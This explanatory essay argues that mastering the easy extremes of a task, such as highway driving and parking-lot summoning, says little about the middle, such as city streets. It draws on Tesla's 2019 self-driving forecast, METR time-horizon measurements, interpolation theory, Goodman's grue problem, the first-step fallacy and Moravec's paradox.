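# Why mastering the easy ends of a task distribution says little about the middle

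## The claim and an example from driving

A machine can usually do some parts of a job before it can do the whole job, so anyone forecasting automation has to judge what those parts reveal about the rest. A common argument is that if a machine can already handle two parts that are far apart, and the remaining work lies between them, it should soon handle that work too. This argument appears in forecasts about cars, household robots and AI software.

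On Tesla's third-quarter earnings call in October 2019, a questioner asked Elon Musk, the chief executive, what he meant by "feature-complete", his term for the next stage of the company's Full Self-Driving option. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk* (2019), he answered that the car would "fill in the gap from low-speed autonomy with Summon". He said it already had "high-speed autonomy on the highway" and still needed "intermediate speed autonomy, which really just means traffic lights and stop signs".

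Both features Musk named already existed. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, handled highways. Smart Summon, new that September, brought a car to its owner across a parking lot or driveway from up to 200 feet away. According to Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019), owners had already used it more than a million times. Speeds on city streets fall between those two settings. CleanTechnica's *How Tesla Will Roll Out Full Self Driving, + Q3 Safety Update* (2019) divided driving by speed in the same way, but it described the medium-speed part in more detail than Musk did, including pedestrians and bicycles that appear from unexpected places as well as signals and signs.

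### What Musk forecast

The forecast was narrower than the name Full Self-Driving suggests. Musk defined feature-complete as "the car able to drive from one's house to work, most likely without interventions", with a person still supervising. He expected a limited release to Tesla's early access program by the end of 2019, a little over two months away. Owners in that program get new software early in exchange for feedback, according to a later Electrek article. Musk called the date "tight" and "not for sure", though he thought the company was on track.

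Musk said a feature-complete car would work "most of the time", not in "every scenario, everywhere on earth", and it would still need a supervising driver. He described three levels of autonomy: first the car drives itself but needs supervision and occasional intervention, then Tesla judges it safe enough to go unsupervised, and finally regulators agree. Electrek's headline put unsupervised operation in the following year, but the remark about filling the gap was only about the supervised car.

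Musk's wording also left open how often the trip to work had to succeed. "Most likely" suggests more than half of all commutes. In January 2020, as Jalopnik's *Elon Musk* (2020) reported, he defined feature-complete more weakly, as "some chance" of getting from home to work with no interventions. One clean trip in twenty would meet that definition. The definition also affected when Tesla could book revenue it had deferred, which was money collected for features it had not yet delivered. Tesla had just booked $30 million of it on the basis of Smart Summon, and Fortune (2019) put the amount still deferred until feature-complete at another $500 million.

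### Ends, middles and tails

A job such as driving involves many tasks, including merging, parking and waiting behind a bus. The job's *task distribution* is the set of these tasks together with how often each one comes up. Two drivers can face quite different distributions. If one commutes forty miles by highway and the other delivers parcels downtown, the same car may serve the first well and the second badly.

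An *easy end* is a part of the task distribution at one extreme of some feature, here speed, where a given system already does well. A person may find the same tasks tiring or difficult. The *middle* is the set of tasks between two easy ends on that feature. Tasks at middling speeds need not be of middling difficulty, and city streets may well be harder than either highways or parking lots. *Interpolation* means inferring performance on the middle from performance at the ends, as one might estimate the temperature at noon from readings at eleven and one.

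Low-speed driving was not all that easy for Tesla in 2019. Two weeks before the call, Consumer Reports had tested Smart Summon at its own facility and in parking lots. Engadget's *Consumer Reports finds Tesla's Smart Summon 'glitchy'* (2019) reports that the feature worked only intermittently, sometimes mistook a parking lot for a public road and shut off, and sometimes veered into the opposite lane. The US road-safety regulator was also looking into parking-lot crashes, according to Autoblog (2019). A critic could therefore have rejected the premise of Musk's argument. But that objection is specific to one product in one month, and one can grant that both ends are easy and still ask what follows for the middle.

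The *long tail* consists of the many kinds of case that are each rare but together common. It is easy to confuse with an end of the distribution, but an end is a position on a scale such as speed, while the tail is defined by frequency. Every part of the distribution has a long tail, including the easy ends. Highways sometimes have mattresses in the road or drivers going the wrong way, and parking lots sometimes have toddlers crouching behind bumpers. Much of the middle is ordinary, such as the junctions with working traffic lights that a city driver meets many times a day.

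The difference matters because a system can fall short in two ways. It may be unable to do common tasks in the middle of the distribution, or it may do common tasks on every kind of road but fail too often on rare ones. Musk excluded corner cases, which make up the long tail, so his forecast was only about the ordinary middle.

How much failure is acceptable in a task depends on whether a human is supervising. A *supervised* system relies on a human ready to take over at once, while a *driverless* one has no one at the wheel. *Reliability* is the share of attempts that succeed, or the number of failures per mile, hour or task. If a supervised car makes one serious mistake a week, its driver can correct it with a moment's effort, provided they catch it, but the same rate in a driverless car could mean a crash a week.

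A reliability figure describes performance on a particular task distribution. Tesla reported one accident for every 4.34 million miles driven with Autopilot engaged, against a national average of one for every 0.5 million. But Autopilot was intended for highways and had a driver supervising, while the national average covers American driving in general. Comparing the two figures doesn't show how the car would perform on city streets or without supervision.

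### The same argument about robots and software

In robotics, the two ends are the factory and the demonstration. An industrial arm repeats a fixed operation, and a humanoid robot does something striking on camera in conditions its makers chose. Household work seems to fall in between, more varied than the arm's work and less spectacular than the demonstration, so it looks within reach. Bloomberg's *Why Humanoid Robots Will Soon Become the Ultimate AI Frontier* (2026) presents humanoids as the general-purpose machine for factories, warehouses and "eventually your home". *General-purpose home robots face sensing test* (Liao, 2026) reports that analysts at the technology publisher DIGITIMES see a harder test than movement, because the robot must understand a home that keeps changing and carry out different functions reliably.

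The software version uses three more terms. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. An *LLM agent* is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to act over many steps. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

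METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates time horizons mainly by paying experts to do each task, timing them, and fitting a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, and the agent usually finishes much faster than the expert. An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate may also be far too low to be useful. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says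 that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

For LLM agents, one end of the distribution is short, self-contained test tasks, and the other is very hard problems whose answers a computer can check, for instance in mathematics. An ordinary project, such as three weeks of changes to a company's billing software, looks longer than the test tasks and less demanding than the hard problems, so observers conclude that agents will soon do it. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share METR's chart of rising horizons with a related suggestion, that AI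 may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, has objected that people are "reading too much into the graph". METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

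### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who distrusts this kind of inference may believe that success at the ends carries no information about the middle, that it carries little, or that mastery of the middle is far off. Each of these beliefs needs different evidence.

The claim that mastering the easy ends of a task distribution gives no information about the middle is hard to defend. A car that follows a highway lane has to detect other vehicles and keep its distance from them, and it needs both skills on city streets. There is also some direct evidence that ability carries over between software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, describes three extra experiments on somewhat more realistic tasks, which gave little sign that progress was slower there. But the paper leaves open that progress could be meaningfully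 slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

Probability gives the claim of little information a more exact form. Let E stand for success at both ends, and M for success on the middle by some chosen date. Write P(M | E) for the probability of M given E. If the ends carried no information, P(M | E) would equal P(M). If they carry little, P(M | E) is only slightly higher than P(M). How much higher depends on a ratio, as Bayes' rule shows:

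odds of M after learning E = odds of M before × P(E | M) / P(E | not M)

The ratio is the probability of having mastered the easy ends if the middle will be mastered by the date in the forecast, divided by the probability of having mastered them if it won't. In 2019, a company one year away from good city driving would very likely have had a highway system and a parking feature, but a company ten years away might well have had both too. The more likely a company that far away is to have both, the closer the ratio is to 1 and the less the forecast should change.

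Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A ratio of 1.5 raises the probability to about 27%, and a ratio of 10 raises it to about 71%. Musk's argument needs a ratio closer to 10, unless the forecaster was already optimistic for other reasons. The realistic ratio is an empirical question, and it may differ for cars, robots and software.

The discussion below concerns only the claim that mastering the easy ends of a task distribution gives little information about the middle. The claim does not predict when the middle will be mastered. A person can accept it and still expect household robots soon because of trials in actual households. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports one such result, announced in September 2026 by Figure, a Californian robot maker, whose humanoids completed 56% of trials of household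 tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. Such results are direct evidence about housework, so a forecaster who has them needs much less evidence from factories and demonstrations.

The claim that the middle is far off is a forecast, separate from the claim that the ends carry little information about it. Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, came close to making this forecast when he doubted that humanoids in the home were "a thing in the foreseeable future", in an article that Longreads (2025) excerpted. The article's reasons for doubt include security, privacy and physical safety, and a robot's record in factories settles none of them. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) differs sharply on the timing and suggests that the home may be the robots' first destination. If The Economist turns out to be right, Theermann's doubt was misplaced, but factory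 work could still have been a poor guide. Likewise, one missed deadline would not show that the ends carry little information.

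## The inference from the ends to the middle, premise by premise

A test result supports a conclusion about untested cases only when combined with assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference. The most modest inference is from tested cases to new cases of the same kind. Three assumptions are enough to support it: the test cases played no part in building the system, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. A highway driving record that meets these conditions supports a forecast about further highway driving. City driving follows a different distribution, so a forecast about it needs further assumptions.

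Musk did not state his. Written out, the inference from two easy ends to the middle has five premises:

1. The middle lies between the ends on some scale, such as speed.
2. Difficulty for the system runs along that same scale, so that tasks get steadily harder from one end to the other.
3. Success changes gradually along the scale.
4. A single ability causes the success at both ends, and it also works in the middle.
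5. The standard of success is the same throughout.

Sometimes all five premises hold. Suppose a program reads scanned text accurately in 8-point and 24-point type of the same font. Small print is harder because each letter covers fewer pixels, there is no reason to expect accuracy to change abruptly at some size in between, the same software reads both sizes, and a wrong letter counts as an error at any size. The program will almost certainly read 14-point type accurately too.

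### Dropping the premises one at a time

A task can be in the middle only if all the tasks are compared on the same scale. The argument about household robots lacks such a scale, since it compares housework with factory work on variety and with demonstrations on spectacle. On variety alone, an ordinary home probably exceeds both the factory and a demonstration whose makers chose the conditions, so housework would not be in the middle. The argument about software is stronger because its tasks can all be compared by length. A hard mathematical problem may take an expert longer than three weeks, which would put a three-week billing project between the short test tasks and the mathematics.

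The inference depends mainly on the premise about difficulty. If tasks get steadily harder from one end to the other, and success falls as tasks get harder, then the system can't do worse in the middle than at the harder end. The premise of gradual change is then unnecessary, because any sudden drop along the way would also lower success at the harder end, where the system does well. But if difficulty doesn't follow the scale, the hardest tasks may lie in the middle, and the forecaster has to rely on the other premises.

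Gradual change limits how deep a dip in the middle can be. Some features of driving can't change gradually because they are either present or absent. A car that ignores traffic lights gets through every green light and fails at every red one, so its performance drops suddenly.

A chess program can play openings and endings extremely well without a single ability behind both. It can take its opening moves from a stored list and, once few pieces remain, its ending moves from a stored table of solved positions. The middle game lies between the two on the scale of moves played, but neither the list nor the table covers it, so the program could play it at any level. Someone who saw only the openings and endings could not tell this program from one that played well throughout.

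The standard of success can also change without anyone noticing. Tesla counted accidents per mile for Autopilot and the number of uses for Smart Summon, while Musk's forecast was about whole trips to work. Suppose a car needs an intervention every ten miles on average, at random. About 90% of its miles will be free of interventions, but only about one in eight of its twenty-mile commutes will be. A forecaster who treats the 90% as the success rate for commutes will greatly overestimate it, even with accurate data about the car.

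### City streets feature by feature

Speed was the scale in Musk's argument, and on speed the first premise is true. Other features of driving give a different picture.

| Feature | Parking lot | City street | Highway | Position of the city street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Walking pace | About 25 to 45 mph | About 55 to 75 mph | Between the ends |
| Crossing traffic | Slow cars leaving spaces and aisles | Cars crossing or turning at speed, at most junctions | Almost none, though vehicles merge and change lanes | Beyond both |
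| Pedestrians and cyclists | Many, near slow cars | Many, near faster cars | Almost none | Perhaps between in number, beyond both in combination with speed |
| Signals and signs that govern right of way | A few stop signs | Traffic lights, stop signs, yield signs, turn restrictions | Almost none | Beyond both |

City streets fall between the ends in speed, but outside their range on most features that involve other road users. The forecast is therefore an extrapolation, a forecast about cases outside the observed range, though it looks like an interpolation because it is stated only in terms of speed.

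The row on pedestrians shows that a case can even lie between the ends on each feature separately but outside their range on a combination of features. In an invented example, a car's encounters with pedestrians fall linearly from 60 an hour at 5 mph to none at 65 mph. A rough index of danger is speed multiplied by encounters per hour, since a faster car needs more room to stop. The index is 300 in the parking lot (5 × 60) and zero on the highway. At 35 mph, with 30 encounters an hour, it is 1,050, more than three times the parking-lot value.

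A defender of the forecast could answer that a task isn't necessarily hard because it lies beyond the ends on some feature. Recognizing a red light might be fairly simple to add to a car that already recognizes other vehicles. That is a fair answer, and the table can't refute it. The table shows only that success on highways and in parking lots provides little or no evidence about red lights, so confidence about them has to come from somewhere else, such as tests of a traffic-light detector. The defender could also dispute the choice of features. City streets may well lie between the ends in lane width, and a longer table would have more rows like that. Which rows matter depends on what makes driving difficult for the system.

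### Interpolation in many dimensions

Machine learning researchers have a definition of "between" that works for any number of features. It uses the *convex hull* of the data points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For two points, the hull is the line segment that joins them, and for pins stuck in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new case is an interpolation if it falls inside the hull and an extrapolation if it falls outside. By this definition, city streets are an interpolation only if a single weighted average of parking-lot and highway cases matches them on every feature. None does, because city streets have a traffic light on every block, while parking lots and highways have almost no traffic lights.

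*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with many features, almost every new case is an extrapolation. It starts from a theorem about points drawn at random from inside a d-dimensional ball. For large d, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier points unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2) / d of them. This threshold is about 26,000 points at 40 dimensions and about 11 trillion at 100. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 dimensions.

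Real data behaved the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took three standard collections of images and measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images as they included more pixels. The share dropped towards zero long before they reached the full image. They repeated the measurement with the 512 numbers that a trained image-recognition network computes for each picture, because the network might arrange pictures more conveniently than raw pixels do. With 10 of those numbers chosen at random, at least 90% of the test images fell inside the hull in all three collections. With 30, the shares were 14%, 1% and zero.

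This result weakens the case for expecting a model to succeed in the middle of a task distribution just because the middle lies between familiar cases. A case that lies between familiar cases on one feature will usually lie outside them once the description includes enough other features. But that is no reason to expect failure. Image-recognition networks do very well on test images that fall outside the hull, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a case falls inside or outside is a poor guide to how well a model will handle it. The next mile of highway, described in enough detail, also lies outside the hull of all the highway miles before it, and the car usually drives it without trouble. So the fact that city streets are an extrapolation doesn't by itself show that they will be hard.

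Researchers disagree about whether the hull is the right definition. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) points out that images, despite their many pixels, often lie on a *manifold* of far fewer dimensions, meaning a curved surface within the larger space. Balestriero and colleagues had already tested an extreme case, with data along a single winding curve, where one number fixes each point's position. The amount of data needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve wound through. So a low-dimensional manifold doesn't by itself make interpolation, as they define it, practical. But it is a reason to prefer a definition that counts a point as between its two neighbors along the curve even when it lies off the straight line joining them.

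A definition of that kind would need the few underlying variables that matter for driving, presumably including cross traffic but not the color of the trucks. The feature table is therefore a better argument than the theorem. It lists specific ways city streets differ from both ends, and these differences require different actions from the car, such as stopping at a line or yielding to a turning bus.

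### What 99% at both ends implies

Suppose a car succeeds on 99% of its tasks at 5 mph and on 99% at 65 mph. Those results are consistent with a success rate of 100%, 50% or zero at 35 mph, because a curve can pass through two fixed points and take any value at the speeds in between.

A limit on the rate of change narrows the possibilities. Let L be the most that success can change, in percentage points, for each extra mile per hour. Starting from either end, success can then fall by at most L for every mile per hour of distance, and the nearer end gives the tighter limit:

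success at speed s ≥ 99 − L × (distance from s to the nearer end)

The guarantee is weakest at the midpoint, 35 mph, which is 30 mph from both ends. There the formula gives a minimum success rate of (99 − 30L)%. That minimum is 96% if L is 0.1, 69% if L is 1, and 39% if L is 2. Once L reaches 3.3, the formula guarantees nothing, because the minimum is zero or below. These are only minimums, so a car with a minimum of 69% may actually succeed 99.9% of the time.

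Even the floor of 96% allows four failures in a hundred tasks, compared with one at the ends. That fourfold rise could matter a great deal in a car without a supervising driver.

The forecaster also needs a value for L, which two measurements 60 mph apart can't supply. One source is an understanding of how the system works. The program that reads scanned text, for example, loses accuracy as letters lose pixels, and an engineer can work out roughly how fast. Without that understanding, the only option is to test at speeds in between. If L is 1, guaranteeing 95% at every speed requires every speed to be within 4 mph of one at which the car has scored 99%. That takes seven more tests, evenly spaced across the middle speeds.

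If every combination of feature values needs its own test, each added feature multiplies the number of tests. Testing nine values of speed takes nine tests, while testing nine values of each of four features takes 6,561. Engineers don't usually test every combination, because they know a good deal about which ones matter. Their confidence about the middle then comes from that knowledge, and the scores at the ends add little to it.

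### Rival generalizations

A separate problem with the fourth premise, about a single ability, is that success at the ends is compatible with many descriptions of the ability behind it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in the 1950s with an invented color word. An object is *grue* if someone first examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore both fit all the evidence, but they predict different colors for the next emerald first examined after the date.

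Nobody believes that emeralds are grue, and Goodman's explanation was that "green" has a long record of successful use in predictions while "grue" has none. Other philosophers have relied more on background theory and on causes. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the problem to tests of AI without choosing between these accounts. If a model does well on a legal test, the result fits "good at legal reasoning", "good at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied", and "good at recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. These descriptions imply the same results on every item in the test, but different results when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law. Adding more test items of the same type may not help distinguish them.

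Two similar descriptions of Tesla's car in 2019 are that it drove well in general and that it drove well only where nothing crossed its path at speed. Both fit a perfect record on highways and in parking lots, but they predict different performance at busy junctions. If both make success at the ends equally probable, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and even a hundred million more highway miles would not change their relative odds.

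Goodman's problem affects every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, including the inference from yesterday's highway driving to tomorrow's, so it isn't by itself a reason to doubt inferences about the middle. The driving case is troubling because the rival description is sensible. "Grue" is a philosopher's invention with no mechanism behind it, but it is easy to imagine a car that handles only uncrossed paths, because its engineers may have built and tested it for exactly those.

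According to Reynolds, several kinds of evidence can separate such rivals. The most direct is a sample of the target cases, here city driving. Testers can also vary the suspected feature, for instance by sending cars across the test vehicle's path at increasing speeds on a closed track. Background knowledge helps them decide which differences are likely to matter, and repeating the test with another system or in another place shows whether the regularity still holds.

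### When two sound inferences don't join

Forecasts often get from the ends to the middle in several steps, each with some support. A highway record suggests good control of the car, good control suggests few errors on city streets, and a supervising driver catches most of the errors that remain. Reynolds states the principle that support for one inference and support for the next don't add up to support for the two combined. The combination can fail in two ways.

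In one of them, the steps don't connect, though a shared word makes them seem to. Reynolds gives an example from legal research. A model answers 90% of test questions correctly when it has the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that looks up its own sources. These figures don't establish that the reviewed memos are reliable. Suppose the product misses a decisive case on 20% of requests, without inventing anything, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include a search for missing cases. Then a fifth of the memos are defective, even though both percentages are still true. The test didn't measure the search for sources, and the lawyers were checking for fabricated citations.

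Something similar happened with legal-research tools, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. A later evaluation that Reynolds cites found that two major products hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. "Driving" may be a shared word of this kind when it covers both keeping to a lane and negotiating a junction.

The other failure can occur even when both steps cover the same cases. Suppose one study finds that cars with better highway records make fewer errors on city streets, and a second study of the same cars on the same streets finds that supervising drivers catch 89% of those errors. In an invented example with two cars, the one with the weaker highway record makes 100 errors in 10,000 city miles, and its drivers catch 95 because they have learned to expect trouble. The better car makes 20 errors, and its drivers catch only 12 because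 errors are rare and their attention has drifted. Together the drivers catch 107 of 120 errors, or 89%, as in the second study.

Applying that average to each car predicts about 11 uncaught errors for the weaker car and about 2 for the better one. The actual numbers are 5 and 8, so the chain of inferences gets even the order wrong. Reynolds shows where the mistake enters. Let B be the highway record, D the errors on city streets and Z the errors that nobody catches. Then:

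P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B), summed over the possible values of D

The second study gives P(Z | D), averaged over all the cars, whereas the formula requires P(Z | D, B). The two are equal only if, given the errors, the highway record makes no difference to how well drivers catch them, but in the example it makes a large difference.

One could object that everyone already knew evidence has to match its use. Reynolds largely accepts this and says that existing theories of test validity already have room for the principle. The principle is useful in practice because it makes people check each link in the chain of inference. It also suggests that a company can skip the chain if it measures uncaught errors on the streets where it plans to operate. The company can then rely on the car in that city without settling whether the car "can drive" in general.

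### The first-step fallacy

Doubts about inferring later success from early success are almost as old as AI. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and pioneer of machine translation, spoke of "the fallacy of the first step". Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts his argument that the distance from not doing a thing to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the distance from doing it badly to doing it correctly. At a conference in 1967, he gave the example that if a computer plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well, nobody can deduce that it will play the rest well.

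Bar-Hillel soon had a chance to test this. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT had told the audience that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt played like a talented player with at least two years' experience, and Bar-Hillel publicly conceded that he seemed to have been wrong. He later went to MIT to play the program. According to Forbes, it answered each of his opening moves by the book within a second or so. On the tenth move he deliberately played a move experts would not recommend. The program took about a minute and a half to reply and made a blunder that lost it the game. Its good opening had come largely from standard moves, which no longer helped once the position was unfamiliar.

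Bar-Hillel was right about the evidence, but his forecasts were much less accurate. Computers went on to master chess, and he had thought high-quality machine translation impossible. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), though otherwise sympathetic to his argument, lists translation among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Good opening moves gave little reason to believe that a program could play chess, and no reason to believe that programs never would.

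Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames overconfidence about AI on four fallacies, starting with the first-step fallacy. She takes the definition from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who described it as the belief that the field has been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since its earliest programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell's modern examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, each of which people called a step towards more general intelligence. She says the unexpected obstacle on the supposed continuum has always been common sense.

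The monkey analogy assumes what it needs to prove. Everyone knows that trees don't reach the moon, but with a new technology, people disagree about whether the present method extends to the goal. An onlooker in 1903 could have made the same objection to seeing the Wright brothers' first flight as a step toward the airliner. The fallacy is to treat a success as evidence that little distance remains, without any reason to think the same method will cover it. This is the fourth premise again. Mitchell is writing about general intelligence, which lies beyond the tasks a machine has mastered, whereas city driving, Musk's goal, was supposed to lie between them. Since city streets turn out to lie beyond both ends on several features, her objection applies to his forecast as well.

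The AI researcher Richard Ngo responded to her choice of GPT-3 in a comment on Eevee's (2021) forum post about the paper. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data and tasks with little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, given the importance of *few-shot learning*, a model's ability to do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a response on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the techniques behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, carried over quickly to MuZero, which also plays Atari video games. The review still accepted that the fallacy is real, partly because researchers expect progress to continue at the same rate when they should expect diminishing returns.

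Ngo was right about GPT-3. It was a step historically, because its successors are the models inside today's LLM agents. His reason was also good, because it concerned how the model succeeded. A chess program's victories show that it can play chess, but a model that picks up many different tasks from a few examples, without retraining, probably has some ability that serves all of them. This is evidence for the fourth premise across a wide range of language tasks. MuZero provides similar evidence for the narrower range of problems where a program can search through possible moves.

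The reply doesn't support the other premises. Few-shot learning doesn't show that the tasks in the middle of a job are no harder for the model than those at the ends, that its success changes gradually from one task to the next, or that a model good enough to impress in a demonstration is reliable enough for work that needs 98% success. So a weaker form of Mitchell's objection still holds, which is that a real step towards a goal can still be a poor guide to how far there is left to go. She doesn't estimate how far that is, either. Another commenter in the thread, lukeprog, complained that without numbers he couldn't tell whether her expectations were more or less optimistic than those of people who had published forecasts.

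Ngo also gave a reason to avoid confident pessimism. Mitchell had stressed that tasks people find hard, such as chess and Go, can be easy for machines, and Ngo replied that mathematics and physics might then turn out to be easy too. A year later, Bill Benzon objected that board games are finite while mathematics is open-ended. LLM agents now solve very hard mathematical problems, so Ngo was right to leave the possibility open, although the success at chess and Go had not shown that this would happen. Tasks in the middle of a distribution may likewise be easier than they look, or harder, if human impressions of difficulty are a poor guide to what is hard for a machine. A forecaster who gives up the second premise should therefore widen the forecast in both directions.

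## What makes a task easy for a machine

The inference's second premise was that tasks get steadily harder from one easy end to the other. To use it, a forecaster needs a way to rank tasks by how hard they are for the machine. People usually rank tasks by how hard they are for people, so they expect a program that can do something experts find difficult to also do what any child can.

### Moravec's paradox

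In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. AI researchers call this observation Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how, in the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played grandmaster-level chess when someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

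Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people aren't very good at it. They overlook how impressive their eyesight is because almost everyone has it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that a skill's age can't be the whole explanation. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds the condition that getting better at the skill must have helped with survival and reproduction. He also suggests that people misjudge difficulty because they call a task hard when the best performers far exceed the average one. Heavy selection leaves little variation between people, so the skills it shaped seem easy.

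In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox, which holds that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for machines and vice versa, on a proper sample of tasks. AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, because they are dull. They also tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving out these two groups can make the paradox appear even if human and machine difficulty are unrelated. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Across all 400, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But if researchers discuss only the 200 tasks on which people and machines differ, every task that is easy for people will be hard for machines,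 and vice versa.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story, because reasoning may depend on the older abilities and not be a separate skill. Moravec's paradox has a mixed record as a forecasting tool. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until it improved dramatically around 2012. Moravec expected general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and listed cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals among their uses.

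A weaker version of the paradox still holds despite these objections. According to *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, difficulty for people and difficulty for computers match poorly, though they aren't opposites. Even this weaker version makes human difficulty an unsafe basis for the second premise.

### Features that help current systems

A forecaster can instead look for features of a task that directly affect the machine's performance, six of which matter a good deal for current systems.

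Plentiful training data makes a task easier for a machine. A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers to fit a set of examples, so it does best on cases that resemble many of them. More data can make up for slow learning. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. But familiarity can also mislead a model. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind rewrote well-known puzzles so that the answers became trivial. Models that solved the originals tended to fail the trivial versions, and their errors suggested they had memorized the originals.

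Fast automatic checking makes *reinforcement learning* possible at scale. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If a program can score an attempt in one second, a thousand processors can score a million attempts in about 17 minutes. If an expert needs ten minutes per attempt, scoring a million would take that expert about 83 working years. Narayanan suggests that this is one reason legal reasoning is harder for AI than chess, since nobody can give a model immediate, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments.

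When a task is completely specified, the machine doesn't have to guess what someone wants, and the checker has something to check against. Frey and Osborne gave a different reason why specification matters in a 2013 paper, which Erdil (2025) quotes in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. They thought computers needed well-specified problems because a programmer had to write rules for every contingency. Nobody writes such rules for a language model. Specification still helps, largely because it makes reinforcement learning easier, but anyone who relied on the old reason would have ruled out much of what language models now do.

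Short tasks offer fewer chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error ruins the result, a hundred-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, shows a similar effect. Across the eleven models tested, each additional milestone in the reference solution raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth. The benchmark's difficulty labels were less informative. Every model scored lower on "advanced" problems than on "easy" ones, but the gap was clear for only one model under the designers' preferred statistical test.

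Performance can also collapse suddenly as tasks get longer. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific investigations. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 96% of five-stage disease-outbreak investigations but only 6% of eight-stage ones. A constant error rate per stage would have predicted about 94% for the longer ones. The model failed once earlier results dropped out of the window of text it could see. A forecaster could not have predicted this from its five-stage score.

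The features that make a task easy or hard can change even along a single scale, such as the length of the solution. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on mazes with gates and switches. Over all 150 attempts, the length of the shortest solution was the best single predictor of progress, explaining 17% of the variation. Among the 69 attempts at mazes solvable in 45 moves or fewer, length explained only about 1%, while the number of gates explained about a quarter. Part of the drop is expected because shorter mazes differ less in length, but length alone would still be a poor guide to which of these mazes were hard.

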